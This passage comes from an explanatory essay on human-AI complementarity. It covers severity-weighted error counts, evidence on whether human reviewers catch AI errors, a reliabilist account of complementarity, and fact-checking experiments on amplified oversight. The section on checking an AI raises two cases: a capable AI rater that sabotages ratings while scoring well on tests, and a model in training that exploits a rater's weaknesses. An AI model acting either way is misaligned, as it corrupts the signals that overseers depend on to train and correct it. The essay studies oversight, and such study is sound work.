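Weighting errors by severity also gives a team more room to improve on a better AI. Suppose the AI makes only 200 errors in 10,000 cases, but 60 of them are still severe. A team can improve accuracy by at most two percentage points. If each severe error counts as 20 ordinary ones (k = 20), the AI's errors have a weighted total of 1,340, including 1,200 from severe errors. A team that prevented 50 of the severe errors but added 250 ordinary ones would reduce that total to 590, although its accuracy would be 96%, compared with the AI's 98%.

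Comparing the team's accuracy with that of unaided people doesn't account for severe errors. At 86%, the team gets 600 more cases right than unaided people do, and that margin would be the same if 100 of its errors were severe instead of 10. This comparison also has to weight errors by severity, and the team can then do worse than unaided people. If unaided people made no severe errors, the team would have the lower weighted error total only if k were below 61.

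Someone should choose k before the experiment, because otherwise anyone who wants a particular result can probably find a value that gives it. The comparison should also include labor, which at the earlier $10 per case makes the team cost $100,000 more than the AI alone. If an ordinary error costs $50, the team is worth paying for only when k exceeds 45.

Severe errors are also rare, so small experiments measure them poorly. In an experiment with 200 decisions per arm, this AI would make about one severe error, with a 30% chance of making none. Showing that the team reduces the severe-error rate from 60 to 10 in 10,000 takes roughly 2,200 decisions per arm, and showing that a team halves a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 47,000. Researchers can include extra severe cases to save time, but people who see a dangerous case every few minutes may watch for them more closely than people who see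 one a month.

### Do human reviewers catch them?

The example assumes that people prevent 50 of the AI's 60 severe errors, and the argument for keeping people involved depends on an assumption like this being true.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the more harmful a missed diagnosis is, the more X-rays should go to radiologists. A person may also be a better reviewer than a second AI, because people's errors overlap less with a model's. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. An oracle that always picked the better answer scored 78.1% to 79.1% on their test questions when choosing between a person and a model, and 74.9% when choosing between the two models.

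Those figures are for unaided people, and the AI's help seems to reduce the advantage. Shi and colleagues asked people to judge whether an AI agent's plan was safe. On detailed plans that were unsafe, unaided people were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for people who saw Sonnet's three candidate answers and 84.9% for people for whom Gemini had broken the question into smaller ones. Accuracy on safe plans improved with help, so an average over all plans would partly hide the decline. Like the study's other comparisons, this one is observational.

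The same thing happened on all the questions the models got wrong. People's accuracy on Sonnet's errors fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help, and their accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help. On the questions the models got right, people's accuracy rose by 7 points with Sonnet's help and 12 points with Gemini's.

These rates change the 10,000-case example a great deal. If reviewers caught 36.7% of the AI's severe errors, they would prevent 22 of the 60, and k would have to be above 11 for the team to have a lower weighted error total than the AI. If they caught 20.6%, they would prevent about 12, and k would have to be above 20. Both thresholds assume that the team still makes 250 extra ordinary errors and that severe errors are as easy to spot as any others, which may not be true.

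Showing people the right answer didn't help much. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its three was right, people picking from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying by AI models, and 16% of the time on a set about alignment and values. The answers were in random order and Sonnet's confidence was hidden, so people weren't simply following a ranking.

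Studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, support the same conclusion. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies and found that people reading a log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

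Reviewing an AI's output can miss errors of omission. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about AI in legal work, distinguishes these from errors of commission. A lawyer can catch a made-up case by looking up the citation. But if the draft leaves out a binding precedent, nothing in the text shows that it's missing, and the lawyer would have to redo the research to notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a related argument that people need to supervise agents while they run, because agents' actions can be harmful or irreversible and reviewing outputs doesn't reliably catch their errors.

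Requiring human review can make things worse when the reviewers can't do the checking, because it creates false assurance. *READY or Not* (2026) raises this danger in a study of AI agents in business. An agent's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much checking it needs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, two systems whose unsupervised accuracy differed by 0.3 points needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of the work to reach the same 76% reliability.

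This evidence comes from particular tasks, mostly artificial ones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes oversight research as largely controlled studies on artificial verification tasks and conceptual work, and finds it disconnected from practice. Organizations could collect better evidence themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for each piece of AI-generated work, whether a person reviewed it, how much AI help the reviewer had, what defects it contained and when they were found. A defect found in production after a reviewer approved the work is a miss. If companies also recorded how severe each defect was, they would have the counts needed for the cost comparison. The paper rates the feasibility of its proposal as low to moderate.

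### Complementarity as evidence instead of a goal

Severe errors are only one thing that an accuracy comparison leaves out. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán collect four criticisms of complementarity, by which they mean the strong standard, in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*:

- It lacks a theory. Tracing it to differences in information and processing, as Hemmer and colleagues do, doesn't explain how a person and an AI compare and reconcile their judgments.
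- It is only measurable afterwards, when the right answers are known, so it can't tell a doctor whether to trust the AI about the patient in the room. Nor is it clear how well a past result holds up after the AI is updated or the people gain experience.
- It is relative. A team that scores 35% achieves it if both members score 30%. An average gain can also hide losses for some groups of people, or come with less accountability.
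- It ignores the size of the gain and what the gain costs in time, training and monitoring.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán would keep the concept of complementarity but treat a record of it as evidence that a particular way of working is reliable. The idea comes from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with Alvin Goldman, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. They apply this to the whole interaction between a person and an AI, so a patient is justified in accepting an AI-assisted diagnosis if the clinic's way of combining doctor and AI is reliable for that kind of diagnosis.

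Evidence of reliability can come from the team's technical performance, including its error patterns and its record of complementarity. It can also come from how well the method fits the field's scientific standards, and from institutional practices such as training, audits and incident reports. A record of complementarity supports the claim that either member working alone would have been less reliable.

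Under this proposal, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. No team can beat a perfect AI, yet a person who simply accepts its answers is following a reliable process. A team of a poor human and a poor AI can outperform both members and still be unreliable. In one of the paper's examples, Jack, a mathematics student, uses a free chatbot that makes plausible mistakes. He checks its steps against his textbooks and corrects it, and it sometimes corrects him. A classmate who copies Jack's homework has some reason to trust it because Jack and the chatbot have done well together before, but that reason is weak when nobody has validated the chatbot for mathematics.

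The paper also gives a formula for whether a gain is worth its cost. The net gain is Δ − λc, where Δ is the team's gain over its better member, c is the cost of the interaction, and λ is the smallest gain per unit of cost that the institution will accept. When the AI is the better member, requiring a positive net gain is the same as the earlier rule v > c / (T − A), with λ = 1/v. In another of the paper's examples, a forensic examiner and a voice-recognition tool usually agree, and the team is only slightly better than either. Each extra round of checking uses up the examiner's time, needs documentation that will hold up under cross-examination, and delays the courts. The lab pursues gains only when this cost is low.

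This proposal handles the very accurate AI better than the strong standard does, since failing to beat such an AI no longer counts heavily against the team. It is less helpful with severe errors. A process is reliable if it *usually* gives adequate results, and the AI in the 10,000-case example avoids a severe error 99.4% of the time. Severity can still count, because the paper includes acceptable error trade-offs among the standards a process should meet. But the paper gives no rule for weighing the kinds of evidence against each other and says their weight depends on context, so two honest assessors could disagree about the same clinic.

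Others still want evaluations to focus on the team's advantage over its members. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), a position paper, proposes that evaluators test whether a team can do a task that neither member could do alone, or do a task significantly better than either could. It agrees that accuracy and speed are too narrow as measures, and predicts that testing teams would encourage developers to build AI systems that are good at asking users useful questions, for example.

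### Why checking an AI calls for beating the AI

The comparison with the AI alone is hard to avoid when people judge the outputs of AI systems. Developers train these systems partly on people's ratings, and also use people's judgments to evaluate and monitor them. As the outputs get harder to judge, training on unreliable ratings starts to reward answers that merely look good. Jain and colleagues call the attempt to fix this with AI help "amplified oversight". But an AI can also do the rating by itself, so a human-AI team that rates less accurately than the AI gives developers a worse signal at a higher price.

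Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI raters become better on average. A model in training might learn to exploit weaknesses specific to an AI rater, and a person with different weaknesses could make that harder. Some ratings are about what people want, so human preferences are the standard for them. A capable AI rater might also sabotage the ratings. These reasons mostly don't depend on average accuracy. For example, an AI rater that planned sabotage could score 98% on a test and still fail on the few cases it meant to sabotage.

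They go further and call complementarity a requirement for effective human oversight under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. That overstates the law, since the article contains no accuracy comparison. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán advise regulators against requiring complementarity, because institutions would optimize for a yes-or-no comparison and neglect the rest of the process. Jain and colleagues also warn that if AI alone consistently outperforms teams, there is "little rationale for retaining humans in most decision-making loops". If "outperforms" refers to accuracy, the 10,000-case example is a counterexample, provided the reviewers do catch severe errors.

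### Ten ways to help a fact-checker

The fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues are the best evidence that a team can beat a stronger AI at this kind of work. The best result, 91.3% accuracy against the AI's 87.7%, came from dividing the sentences between people and the AI and giving the people the right kind of help. Finding that kind of help took ten parallel experiments.

The AI checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Eight groups of people each saw a different selection of these parts, one saw a "debate" in which the AI argued for both verdicts, and one worked unaided. Each group had about 72 people and worked on the 611 sentences where the AI's confidence was 75% or lower. The analysis focused on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, on which unaided individuals scored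 69.3%.

The only help that significantly improved on that was showing people the search results and the selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. People who got this help scored 73.3% (p = 0.023). The table shows why it worked.

| | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| People who saw search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

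The gain in the left-hand column is significant, but the small gain in the right-hand column isn't. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did better still when the AI was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The debate had no clear effect. Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have stopped reading it, since it had twice as much text as any other version.

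To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers repeated the evidence-only version with 264 people. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which produced the 91.3%. Some of that improvement may come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. A later round supports this, since unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. Dividing the sentences between the AI and unaided people reached 90.3%, up from 89.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing people everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them significantly worse.

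The division of labor also leaves many of the AI's errors unreviewed. The 280 uncertain sentences contain about 111 of the AI's 236 errors. The other 125 are among the 1,638 sentences that no person reviews because the AI was more confident about them. Even perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. If the severe errors tend to be ones the AI is confident about, this design would miss most of them while still achieving strong complementarity on accuracy.

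Two 2026 follow-ups led by Jain, one by Xu and colleagues and one by Shi and colleagues, did not match the first result. Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement than Xu and colleagues, since unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all their questions. They tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the combined result averaged 0.3 points below the better member of the pair.

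The main obstacle was that confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, and Gemini's was higher 68% of the time. Agreement among the three human raters was higher for the right one 64% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Adjusting the confidence figures to match actual accuracy did not reliably improve the separation.

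Shi and colleagues did not test the evidence-only help that had worked for fact-checking, but they call it a promising place to start. They recommend trying it on questions that the AI gets confidently wrong, which a person may never see if the work is divided between people and the AI by confidence.
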